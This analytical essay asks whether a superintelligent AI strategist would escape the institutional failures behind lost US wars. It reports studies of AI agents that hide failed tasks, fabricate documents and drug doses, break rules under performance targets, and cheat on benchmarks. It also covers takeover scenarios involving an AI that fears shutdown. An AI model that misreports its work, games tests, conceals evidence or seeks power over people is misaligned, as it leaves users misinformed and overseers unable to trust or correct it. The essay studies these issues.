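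Hanson also says that perfectly matched values are consistent with quite poor coordination, as the two-copy example shows. His other objections are less certain to apply to an AI than to an emulated brain, because developers might design an AI with values that are easier to inspect. The difficulty of inspecting values should also shrink with intelligence, since a superintelligence could come to understand its own workings far better than anyone now understands a neural network. Until then, a copy that tests another copy's loyalty may itself have drifted in the same direction.

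### Aims and measures

A copy of the strategist in one district could infer very little about what to do this week from the goal "win the war." The strategist would have to set nearer goals, such as opening a road or cutting the insurgents' recruitment, and choose how to measure whether its copies had reached them.

Copies with shared goals would have an advantage over the officers in Vietnam. A company commander could gain from a high body count even when it did nothing for the war. A copy that cared only about the campaign would gain nothing from a misleading figure, and should report the figure's faults as soon as it noticed them. This would remove much of the pressure behind Goodhart's law. The pressure would return if the copies kept learning in the field and their training rewarded whatever had raised the figure, because a system can learn to inflate a score even if it has no career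 to advance.

Even honest measures can mislead a strategist that uses them to choose among many plans. Suppose the plans' true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate includes a random error with the same distribution. If the strategist picks the best-looking of ten plans, the estimate will average about 2.2 and the true value about 1.1. If it picks from a thousand, the estimate will average about 4.6 and the true value about 2.3. The wider search finds a better plan but also roughly doubles the overestimate. A strategist that knew how large its errors were could correct for this by halving every estimate, so greater intelligence should solve most of this problem.

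A superintelligent strategist cannot correct for an error it does not know about. Developers could not train it on thousands of real wars, so they would probably use simulated ones. If the simulation represented battles well but village politics badly, training would favour plans that won battles. The strategist could then resemble the US Army of 1965, which had prepared to fight the Soviets in Europe, except that every copy of the strategist would have the same bias. A more intelligent system might notice how the simulation differed from the real war. But it might also have learned to pursue victory as defined in the simulation, and would then have no reason to change its plans.

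Sotala describes an extreme version called wireheading, in which a mind alters itself so that it seems to be reaching its goals when it is not. He adds that such a mind may no longer want to undo the change. A strategist that foresaw the danger could refuse such changes or test them on copies of itself first, so intelligence helps if the strategist still has the right goal when it runs the tests.

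An outside check would help more. Patel says that a company's internal planning can drift from the market, and that profits and losses pull it back. A war also provides such a check, but only slowly, and the final result comes once, after the strategist has made most of its decisions.

### Friction from the information system itself

In *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020), Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who served as a US Navy officer in Iraq, examines why armies with excellent computers still get confused. He argues that their performance depends on "information practice", the way people use their technology in actual operations. Good practice requires that the organisation's way of handling information fit the enemy's behaviour.

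The Royal Air Force's command system suited the problem it faced in the Battle of Britain in 1940. The problem was well defined because German bombers had to cross the sea to reach an island. The RAF could therefore build a centralised system of radar stations, some 1,000 observation posts and standard procedures, and it worked. When an enemy becomes less predictable, a standard system may keep producing orderly but outdated pictures of the situation.

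Users then start to improvise. In the 1990s, National Guard F-16 fighter pilots worked with programmers at the Georgia Institute of Technology on FalconView, a mapping program for planning flights. Pilots liked it because it was easy to use, but homemade systems like it kept clashing with the military bureaucracy. Improvisation can also leave each group with tools and habits that others do not share. If the enemy then settles into a regular pattern, the organisation does better to standardise again. Lindsay expects armies to repeat this cycle because each side keeps adjusting to the other.

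A unified strategist would escape some of this friction. In *Book Review*, which introduces a set of reviews of Lindsay's book, Grossman highlights its account of Navy SEALs in Iraq, whose aggressive culture lowered the quality of the information their unit collected. Copies of the strategist need not have such a culture. They could also rewrite their software in hours, without users having to argue with a procurement office.

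A single strategist would still face the conflict between standard and local methods. Bostrom himself notes that direct memory transfer requires standard formats. If every copy describes villages in the same categories, the copies can pool their knowledge immediately. A copy that finds something the categories leave out must either omit it or record it in a form the others cannot yet use, which fits Lindsay's observation that in information systems "the technologies designed to reduce uncertainty become new sources of it". An enemy has good reason to hide in the gaps between categories.

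Greater intelligence should let the strategist complete each round of the cycle faster, which might be enough against a slow enemy. But the cycle would continue as long as the enemy could still change its behaviour.

It is hard to say how much this friction matters. Stephen Biddle, who researched the surge, reviewed Lindsay's book in Grauer, Biddle and colleagues (2021), *Roundtable XII-9*. He thought its chapter on Iraq explained what he had seen in other headquarters better than any other account he had read, but he objected that the four case studies do not always connect information practice with military power and that Lindsay's reasons for choosing them are unclear. The book is good evidence that information systems create confusion of their own, but it cannot show how much those systems would hinder a strategist that had designed them itself.

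### Several AIs, or an AI with a human commander

If several AIs with different goals shared command of a campaign, many of the problems of divided command could return. Bostrom warns that not every pair of machine intelligences could easily exchange memories. Each AI would also have a reason to slant what it told the others, and greater intelligence on either side would not raise the limit on what a biased adviser can convey.

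They might still coordinate better than the Army and the Marines did. Shulman suggests that two groups of copies that distrust each other could form joint inspection teams to enforce an agreement. The organisers would regularly reset the inspectors to a saved state, so that they could not carry military secrets home, and would keep their messages short and public. Human agencies cannot do this, because their inspectors remember what they see. Hanson thinks familiar arrangements such as contracts and property rights could achieve most of the gains from coordination anyway. Systems from different developers might also make different mistakes, which would give them some of the independence that copies lack.

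An AI that only advised a human command would leave most of these failings in place. Generals would still rotate, prefer good news and protect the interests of their own services, and they would decide what to ask the AI. The AI would at least remember what earlier staffs had learned, but long-serving civilians at NATO's headquarters in Kabul also remembered, and commanders rarely listened to them.

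In his essay, Patel expects the principal-agent problem to disappear inside an automated company but to get worse between the company and its shareholders, who would know almost nothing compared with the AIs running it. A general with a superintelligent adviser would be in the shareholders' position. He could approve recommendations he did not understand, in which case the AI would effectively be in command, or he could overrule them without knowing what he was giving up. A more intelligent adviser could explain its reasons more clearly, but it could also give a false explanation that he would find just as convincing.

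## Do today's AI systems misreport, forget and fail to coordinate?

Today's AI systems, though far less capable than a superintelligent adviser, already give people false reports. Many are agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a file reader. In 2025 and 2026, researchers caught agents claiming work they had not done, losing what they had learned and interfering with each other's work. Some of these failures may only reflect limited ability and disappear as models improve. They would be more relevant to a future AI strategist if they had the same causes as in an army: rewards for good news, the departure of experienced people, and divided goals.

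### Files that nobody had downloaded

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents hide failures from users the way subordinates hide them from superiors. They gave 11 models 200 tasks that no agent could complete as asked. In some, the file-reading tool did not work. In others, the file contained nothing relevant, or the agent had to download a document that did not exist. Nobody threatened the agents or encouraged them to lie.

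Guo and colleagues define deception as a final report that makes a failed task look like a success. Because they had arranged the failures themselves, they could have another model, GPT-5, check whether each agent's final answer mentioned the problem. When the reading tool was broken, the agents failed to mention it in an average of 62.5 percent of cases. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate, at 27.5 percent, and Kimi-k2 the highest, at 97.5 percent. When the document did not exist, the agents wrote a fake one in 45 percent of cases. One agent could not find the dose of a drug, so it picked a number and added a plausible explanation. The figures for single models are rough because each model had only about forty tasks of each type.

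Guo and colleagues also tested what made the agents hide failures. Many of the instructions required an answer in a fixed form, such as one of several options. When they removed this requirement for three models, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5 to 47.5 percent for one, from 87.5 to 52.5 percent for another, and from 95 to 72.5 percent for the third. Much of the agents' misreporting therefore looks more like a response to an impossible demand than like ambition. The colonel in Iraq who had to fill in a spreadsheet for 150 polling stations was in a similar position, since his form had no good place for "we could not do this".

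Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problem also lowered the rates for the same three models, from 64 to 25 percent, from 83 to 50 percent and from 78 to 30 percent. Guo and colleagues call these reductions limited. That seems a little harsh, but a user who has asked for honesty would still miss a quarter to a half of the failures.

They suggest two causes. Developers train models to give answers that look helpful and complete, and this habit persists when the information is missing. Error messages also appear as brief notes in the middle of a long task, often with no instruction about what to do next, so an agent may treat them as minor. The first cause is a kind of reward for good news, but an officer shades a report because of what he expects to gain, while the agent gains nothing from the user and is repeating a habit that any reward reinforced earlier, during training.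 An army could change its promotion rules and expect officers to notice, but a developer would have to train the habit out.

### Agents with targets to meet

*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds the incentives that Guo and colleagues left out. It uses 1,532 pairs of tasks set in professions such as medicine, aviation and finance. Both tasks in a pair had the same facts and tools, but one added a reward, a threat, a chance to escape checking or a conflict between goals. In one pair, an editor warned that missing the deadline would mean failure and possibly replacement. Across nine recent models, these additions raised the rate of deception by an average of 42 percentage points. On long tasks, Grok 4.5's rate rose from 3 percent to nearly 100 percent.

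In the tasks that required using tools and reporting the results, offering a reward produced the highest rate of deception in eight of nine models, and threats produced the lowest in seven. An officer who lied for a promotion would fit this pattern, but some of the additions come close to ordering a false report. In one, the department required the agent to preserve the original conclusion without reopening the review. An agent that complied may have been obeying an instruction rather than seeking a reward.

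Another test, with Claude Opus 5, supports this doubt. The model deceived in 58.7 percent of cases when offered only a reward. When Xu and colleagues added a threat, a conflict and an opportunity to the same tasks, the rate fell to 19.3 percent, and refusals rose from 24 to 57 percent. They think the combination made the manipulation obvious to the model. An ambitious officer, by contrast, would presumably lie more if he also faced a threat and knew that nobody would check. Xu and colleagues tested only one model and added the conditions in a fixed order, so the result may not hold for other models or other orders.

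Knowing the rules does not stop AI models from breaking them. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 scenarios with strong performance targets. The models broke ethical, legal or safety rules at rates ranging from 0 to 62.8 percent, and most did so in at least a quarter of cases. Some later judged their own actions unethical. One model never broke a rule, which suggests that the failing is avoidable, at least in those scenarios.

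Having a goal does not seem to be enough to cause misconduct. *CoffeeBench* (2026) put agents in charge of simulated coffee businesses and told them only to maximise net income. The researchers saw no misconduct, and no agent fixed prices with its rival or even sent it a message. If this holds more widely, misconduct comes less from having a goal than from having a numerical target and a penalty for missing it.

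### Three scores for one model

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems, tried to measure the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The test suite, which METR had enlarged in January (METR 2026), contained 228 tasks, including 31 that would take a person at least eight hours.

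GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to score these attempts, and the choice changed the result enormously:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
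|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the suite can measure reliably |

An example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts 30 long tasks, solves 9 honestly, cheats on 12 and fails the other 9. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure and 70 percent if it counts as success. If the testers discard the 12 tasks, the rate is 50 percent, but they lose two-fifths of their evidence about long tasks.

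Detecting the cheating therefore did not fix the measurement, because scoring a cheat as either a failure or a success requires an assumption about whether the model could have solved the task honestly. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours the model would be about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both. METR used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model's abilities were not much beyond those of the best existing models.

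The body count in Vietnam had a similar weakness, since the people who gained from a high number also produced it. Honest officers could have gone back and counted the bodies, but METR cannot be sure that a model will attempt the same tasks honestly on a rerun. METR does say the wording of the instructions probably affects how much a model cheats.

Goodhart's law describes what the model did well, but the cause of the behaviour is uncertain. Training may have rewarded the model for passing tests by any means, or the model may not have understood which methods the task allowed. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to investigate their most serious incidents, particularly what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training produced them, so the answer is probably not yet known.

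### Starting again from the notes

An officer who spends a year in a district learns from it even if he writes nothing down, but a language model's internal numbers are set in training and normally stay the same while it works. What it finds out during a task therefore exists only in its context, the text it can read at one time. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied agents whose program added each action and its result to the end of the context and cut some of the text once it reached a limit. For longer jobs, developers can have an agent write a summary to begin a new session with.

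The same model begins the next session with all its general skill, but its only information about the job is what the summary contains. This resembles a unit rotation with only a written handover.

An experiment on cheating suggests how much such a handover can lose. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) first showed agents a record in which an earlier cheat had passed, then gave them a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70 percent cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had also been empty. When fresh agents took over with only the earlier agents' written notes, 39 percent cheated. The increase was 38 percentage points within a conversation and 7 points after the handover, so the notes carried over less than a fifth of the effect.

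That loss was welcome because it removed a bad habit. Useful knowledge might survive better, since an agent would have a reason to write it down. Still, the result suggests that a summary can leave out something that strongly affects what an agent does next.

Keeping the full memory has the opposite risk, because it also preserves ways to cheat. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three models each played 20 series of ten Wordle games, with their earlier games kept in memory. The hidden word was available to a player who looked in the right place. The models often needed several wins and losses to find this shortcut, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again. An army with perfect institutional memory would presumably also preserve its shortcuts, such as filling in the storyboards without doing the work.

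Neither experiment measured how much useful knowledge the notes or the memory preserved, so neither can show what memory tools would recover on a job lasting weeks. Finding out would require giving the same long task to agents with a full record, with summaries and with neither, then comparing their results.

An agent also has to find the right item in what it has kept. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) gave one agent a library of skills and found that it chose well until the library passed a certain size. It then struggled mainly because some skills were too similar to tell apart, and arranging them in a hierarchy helped. SIGAR's staff saw a similar problem among people when they found a study of earlier American aid that nobody at USAID knew existed.

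AI agents lose knowledge as the Army did, but mostly for a different reason. The Army lost it because a personnel rule sent people home, while an agent loses it because of a technical limit on how much text it can use. Engineers can work on that limit without persuading anyone to serve longer or read a predecessor's files.

### Teams with one user

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined seven systems in which several language-model agents divide up a task, often with roles such as programmer and tester. The study collected 1,642 records of these teams at work. The teams failed at 41 to 86.7 percent of their tasks, depending on the system. A single agent would have failed at many of these tasks too, so the rates don't measure how many failures poor coordination caused.

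Cemri and colleagues sorted the faults into 14 types in three groups. System design accounted for 44.2 percent, including agents that ignored the task's requirements or repeated finished steps. Another 32.3 percent arose between agents, such as when one failed to ask for clarification or ignored another's input. Weak checking accounted for the remaining 23.5 percent. Outright memory faults were rare. Lost conversation history made up 2.8 percent of all faults and unexpected restarts 2.2 percent, though some of the repeated steps may also have been a kind of forgetting.

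These agents did not have the divided goals found in militaries, because they all worked for one user and none had a budget or a branch of service to protect. Cemri and colleagues blame the way people had organised the teams, which makes the failing institutional even though self-interest played no part. The obvious alternative explanation is that the models were weak, since the study used ones that are now old.

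Kim and colleagues tested the effect of organisation more directly by running 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, with the same tools and instructions and roughly equal computing budgets. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinating agent raised the average score by 81 percent, from 0.349 to 0.631. On a Minecraft planning task, agents that worked separately lowered the average score by 70 percent, from 0.568 to 0.170.

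The teams did well when the job had separate parts and badly when each step depended on the one before, even though every member had the same goal. The working records show why. To make a wall in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third to do the crafting, though only the third agent's work was necessary. In financial analysis, by contrast, several agents could search different sources at once and then combine their findings.

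Checking also limited errors. Errors grew 17.2 times when agents worked separately and nobody compared their answers, but only 4.4 times when a coordinating agent checked them. These figures are based on the extra work that coordination failures caused. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

Larger teams must put more effort into communication. If every agent reads a message from every other agent in each round, four agents have 12 messages to read and sixteen have 240. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that the amount of text processed rose roughly with the square of the number of agents. With more agents, performance rose to a peak, then declined as the agents repeated or contradicted one another.

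AI agents have no careers to protect, but they can also make the errors a headquarters makes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a group of agents that criticised one another's forecasts until the one correct minority view disappeared. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any evidence. These two cases do not show how common the errors are, but a confident report can evidently pass through a chain of agents even when none of them gains anything from it.

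The closest AI counterpart to rival services would be agents that work for different people and keep information from one another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies such teams and finds some failures that do not occur in a team with a shared workspace. For instance, one agent may never find out that another has exactly the ability it needs, though this failure comes from separation as much as from rivalry.

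Newer models may have less need to work in teams. Kim and colleagues found that once a single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks, adding others tended to make the results worse. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that anyone who proposes using a team of agents to serve users should have to prove that it is worthwhile. A software developer can sometimes respond to poor coordination by giving the whole job to one very good agent, which an army cannot do with an officer.

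Some recent agents also coordinate much better than the older studies suggest. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found hundreds of agents had acted together without being told to. A single incident cannot show how often such cooperation succeeds, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI teams are bound to fall into confusion.

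### Are newer models more honest?

The best evidence of improvement concerns cheating on software tests. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,810 passing attempts on various tests to see whether the agent had earned the pass. In one test, SWE-Bench Pro, an agent has to fix a fault in a program whose stored history sometimes contained the solution.

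Cheating on this test first became much more common and then fell sharply. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on 24 percent of the tasks reviewed, Claude Fable 5 on 73 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 on 11 percent. Among OpenAI's models, the figure rose from 2 percent with GPT-5.1 to 68 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to none of 96 tasks with GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which had cheated on 12 of those 13, so the newer model apparently failed where the older one had cheated.

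Luo and colleagues call these comparisons rough because the models did not all have the same access to the internet or to the stored history. Their method also treats a pass as legitimate unless there is evidence against it, so a cheat that left no trace would look like progress. METR had raised this worry in June, before either of the newer models appeared. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, and said that a much cleaner record in later models might mean they had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

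A good result on one test is also a poor guide to results on another. GPT-5.6 Sol, the worst cheater METR had found, had the lowest deception rate of the nine models in DecepEval, about 2 percent, when the tasks contained no added incentive to deceive. With an incentive, its rate rose to between 32 and 48 percent, depending on the type of task. Nor were more capable models reliably more honest. They generally deceived less in DecepEval's tool-use tasks but tended to deceive slightly more in its coding tasks. In coding tasks with an incentive, Claude Opus 5 deceived in 64 percent of cases and the smaller, older Claude Haiku 4.5 in 28 percent.

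Training against deception can work, but perhaps only in situations similar to those it covered. OpenAI had taken specific measures against deception in GPT-5, and Guo and colleagues think this is why the model always reported that it could not download a document that did not exist. When the document existed but GPT-5 had no tool for downloading it, the model did not report the problem in 72.5 percent of cases.

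## How much do these lost wars say about a superintelligent strategist?

The sceptic generalises from three wars that information-rich militaries failed to win to a conflict that nobody has seen. If institutional failings caused the defeats, the wars are weak evidence that a unified strategist would also lose, because it would avoid most of those failings. They are better evidence if the causes were determined enemies, weak allies and politics at home, but mainly about strategists who share the Americans' aims and accept the same limits.

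On either explanation, the wars did not directly test superior intelligence. The Americans had far more aircraft, computers and analysts than the Viet Cong or the Taliban, but people did the thinking on both sides, and nobody has shown that the American generals were cleverer. The computer used to grade the hamlets could not generate a better strategy. The sceptic therefore has to argue that the same obstacles would have stopped a much better thinker, which is more plausible for some obstacles than for others.

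### Different aims and limits

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Weisiger (2025) draws on the American wars to discuss a country that is first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. He accepts that the country would gain real military advantages. But he points out that the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a lack of military strength.

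That is convincing for a government that uses AI for the same purpose, but an AI with its own aims might want something else. The United States chose to use only a small share of its strength in these wars, but a strategist that did not care about casualties or the next election could use much more. The United States also wanted governments that local people would accept, so it could not simply push aside the governments in Saigon or Kabul. And it could go home, whereas an AI that expected people to shut it down if it lost would have as much at stake as its enemies.

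The Gulf War of 1991 shows how much the aim matters. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay on AI and military power, uses it to illustrate what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

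But the coalition's aim was to drive that army out of Kuwait. The occupation that began in 2003 had to settle who would govern Iraq, which proved much harder. A strategist that only had to destroy its opponents' forces would face a task like the one in 1991. If it needed millions of people to obey or work for it, its task would be closer to the occupation.

Some of the differences count against the AI. The United States entered each war with the strongest armed forces in the world and a homeland that its enemies could not invade. A new AI system would have neither advantage. It would depend on people for its computers and electricity, and at first it might be much poorer than its opponents. If so, Vietnam would be an awkward precedent for the sceptic, because the poorer side won that war.

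### Obstacles that would remain

Until machines could do all its physical work, the strategist would have to act through people with their own aims, as Thieu and Maliki had. It could negotiate with thousands of them individually, which no embassy could, and drop the ones who cheated. Weisiger doubts that any message, however well written, could persuade people to act against their core interests. He also expects nationalist resistance to harden if people think the messages they receive are AI propaganda. The second claim seems safer than the first, for which he gives little evidence.

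Some local knowledge would also stay hidden, as it did in Iraq until insurgents changed sides. A strategist that could read every phone would learn a great deal, but people who know their phones are monitored can have relatives carry their messages instead.

Opponents would also adapt. Weisiger argues that people at war learn to avoid being predictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose much of the time. Suppose guerrillas can bring weapons along either of two trails, and the strategist can watch only one. If the guerrillas choose by tossing a coin before each trip, the strategist will catch half the convoys on average, however intelligent it is. It could do better by finding a way to watch both trails, or by noticing that the guerrillas have stopped tossing the coin and fallen into a habit. Intelligence is most useful when it changes the available choices, but the guerrillas will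 be trying to change them too.

An AI might try to win with one surprise attack, before anyone could adapt. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes an essay by the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks AGI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. The task is extremely complex, and nobody can rehearse it in the real world. The defender can also use decoys, act at random and keep its systems off the network. The American armies had years to correct their mistakes, but a strategist that relied on one attack would have to get it right the first time.

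### Data and judgement

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) gives a more general reason to doubt that AI can run a war. Avi Goldfarb studies the economics of AI, and Jon Lindsay is the former naval officer who wrote about information practice. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from the data, and judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome matters.

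Suppose a car is approaching a checkpoint, and a machine estimates a 5 percent chance that it carries a bomb. Let *B* be the harm if a bomb gets through and *I* the harm if the soldiers shoot innocent people. Shooting does less expected harm than waiting only if

0.05*B* > 0.95*I*,

which means that *B* must be more than 19 times *I*. The machine can supply the 5 percent, but somebody has to decide whether a bomb would be 19 times worse.

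When a good becomes cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), an earlier version of the argument, gives the example of cheap bread, which increases the demand for butter. Machine learning has made prediction easy, so armies will make far more predictions. Each one needs data and judgement, so both become more valuable.

A business can often collect plenty of data and state its goals in advance, but in war data are scarce and unreliable, and people disagree about what they are fighting for. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect machines to take over much of logistics and administration, while people remain better at strategy and command. They add that a clever enemy will "attempt to change the problem" if AI becomes good at solving it.

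Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, adds that AI companies work under the rule of law and have many chances to train their systems, whereas war is lawless and rare. He cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on the software for President Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas argued that before a war, nobody could test the software under realistic conditions or know what the enemy's decoys would look like.

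Someone who expects a superintelligence to win can answer that it would supply both the data and the judgement. It could collect data by breaking into its opponents' networks, or by having its copies talk to anyone with a phone. It could also learn more from limited data.

*WARBENCH* (2026) tested language models on 136 military scenarios and found that the quality of their decisions dropped sharply once a certain amount of information was missing, rather than declining gradually. When the researchers hid the terrain and the location of civilians but left the troop numbers visible, the models often just compared the numbers. American intelligence staffs in Vietnam similarly relied too much on counting battalions.

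A more intelligent system should handle gaps much better, so the *WARBENCH* result may not last. Information that never reaches the system is a harder problem. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, thinks this will remain common because some information is difficult to collect and hostile AI systems will plant false data.

The reply about judgement is stronger. Goldfarb and Lindsay were writing about tools that serve a human organisation, and in their earlier paper they distinguish the machine learning behind the recent excitement from any progress towards surpassing the human mind. A strategist with its own aims would already know which outcomes it preferred. It would still have to work out what those aims implied at a particular checkpoint, but that mostly means predicting consequences.

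Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, rejects this reply. He puts the chance of AGI close to zero, and if he is right, there will be no superintelligent strategist to worry about. He also says judgement is as much a human function as it was in the Bronze Age, because computers, in the philosopher John Haugeland's phrase, "don't give a damn". But a chess program doesn't care about winning either, and it beats every human player. Lindsay would presumably say that war is different because people kill and die for their commitments, and a machine with no commitments will misjudge them. That could be true, but historians and spies often predict the behaviour of people whose commitments they don't share.

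*The Prompt War* (2025) gives the believer a little support. It asked AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whether to launch a military intervention in 640 invented cases, and ran each case 100 times. The answers were very consistent across models, and depended most on support at home and the probability of victory. The models could evidently weigh considerations consistently. But consistent answers can still be wrong, and the models received the probability of victory, which Johnson's advisers had to guess.

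### An illustrative update

A simple calculation shows how far the history should change anyone's mind. Let *p* be the probability that institutions were the main cause of the defeats. Suppose a well-organised strategist would win a share *a* of such wars if they were, and a smaller share *b* if they were not. Its overall chance of winning is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

If *a* is 80 percent, *b* is 20 percent and the two explanations are equally likely, the chance is 50 percent. If the evidence then lowers *p* from 50 to 30 percent, the chance falls to 38 percent (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2).

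To move that far, a reader has to think the evidence is about 2.3 times as likely if institutions were not the main cause as if they were (0.7 / 0.3). Someone might think this of South Vietnam's collapse, which came after pacification had improved.

The 80 and 20 percent are invented, and other figures give quite different answers:

| Wins if institutions were the cause | Wins if they were not | Overall at 50–50 | Overall at 30–70 |
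|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 38% |
| 95% | 5% | 50% | 32% |
| 60% | 40% | 50% | 46% |
| 80% | 60% | 70% | 66% |
| 40% | 10% | 25% | 19% |

The drop is always 20 percent of the gap between *a* and *b*. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would usually win under either explanation, as in the fourth row, has little reason to care which one is right.

The calculation also treats the explanations as alternatives, when both may be partly true. Suppose American institutional failings and Saigon's weakness both contributed to the defeat in Vietnam. If either alone was enough to lose the war, a well-organised strategist would still have lost, and *b* is the right figure. If the defeat required both, removing the institutional failings would have prevented it, and *a* is the right figure. Historians who agree that both mattered may therefore disagree about whether a better strategist could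 have avoided defeat.

All of these percentages are for wars like Vietnam. Suppose someone thinks there is a 25 percent chance that a conflict with a superintelligent AI would resemble such a war and, for unrelated reasons, gives the AI a 70 percent chance of winning if it doesn't. With the first row's figures, the overall chance of an AI victory falls from 65 to 62 percent when *p* falls from 50 to 30 percent. The drop is 3 points instead of 12 because most of the overall estimate doesn't depend on these wars.

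### What each side can still argue

Sceptics have a stronger case if they drop the broad claim that intelligence is weak in war and ask how an AI would deal with particular obstacles. A strategist without an army would need people's cooperation more than the United States did, and the United States has a poor record of getting it from unwilling allies. Even a good plan can be risky. Weisiger gives the example of Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which depended on a successful deception. If the French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off the attacking army. An AGI might find the best plan available, but it would still be taking a risk, possibly with its own survival.

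Someone who expects a superintelligence to win can accept all of this, because the AI would not have to fight that kind of war. *AI Can Win a Conflict Against Us* compares people facing a superintelligence to chimpanzees facing people, or to an ordinary player facing the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The player can't predict Carlsen's moves but can predict the loss. The argument depends on there being a wide range of possible strategies. One that the essay suggests is outcompeting people economically and building up wealth, which doesn't require control over villages.

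Poker is a fairer comparison than chess, which favors the better strategist because both players can see the whole board. A very good poker player loses many hands to luck and hidden cards but still takes most of the money over a long night. An AI would have a similar advantage if it could survive its early losses, but not if people would shut it down after its first failed attempt, because luck or hidden information could decide a single attempt.

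History contains some one-sided conquests as well as the American defeats. Lindsay's 2023 article mentions Hernán Cortés in Mexico and the battle of Omdurman in Sudan, where British-led troops with machine guns destroyed a much larger army in 1898. He considers such cases exceptional because armies usually change once their enemies have better weapons. Someone who believes in a superintelligent strategist's advantage can reply that the gap might open too quickly for anyone to catch up.

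*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for superintelligence, reaches the opposite conclusion to Lindsay's. It argues that when a much smarter and "better organized" agent arrives, it usually rebuilds its surroundings to suit itself. But if the winners in its examples were both smarter and better organised, we cannot tell from them which advantage mattered. Cortés also had thousands of local allies, so his conquest is poor evidence about what an invader could do without them.
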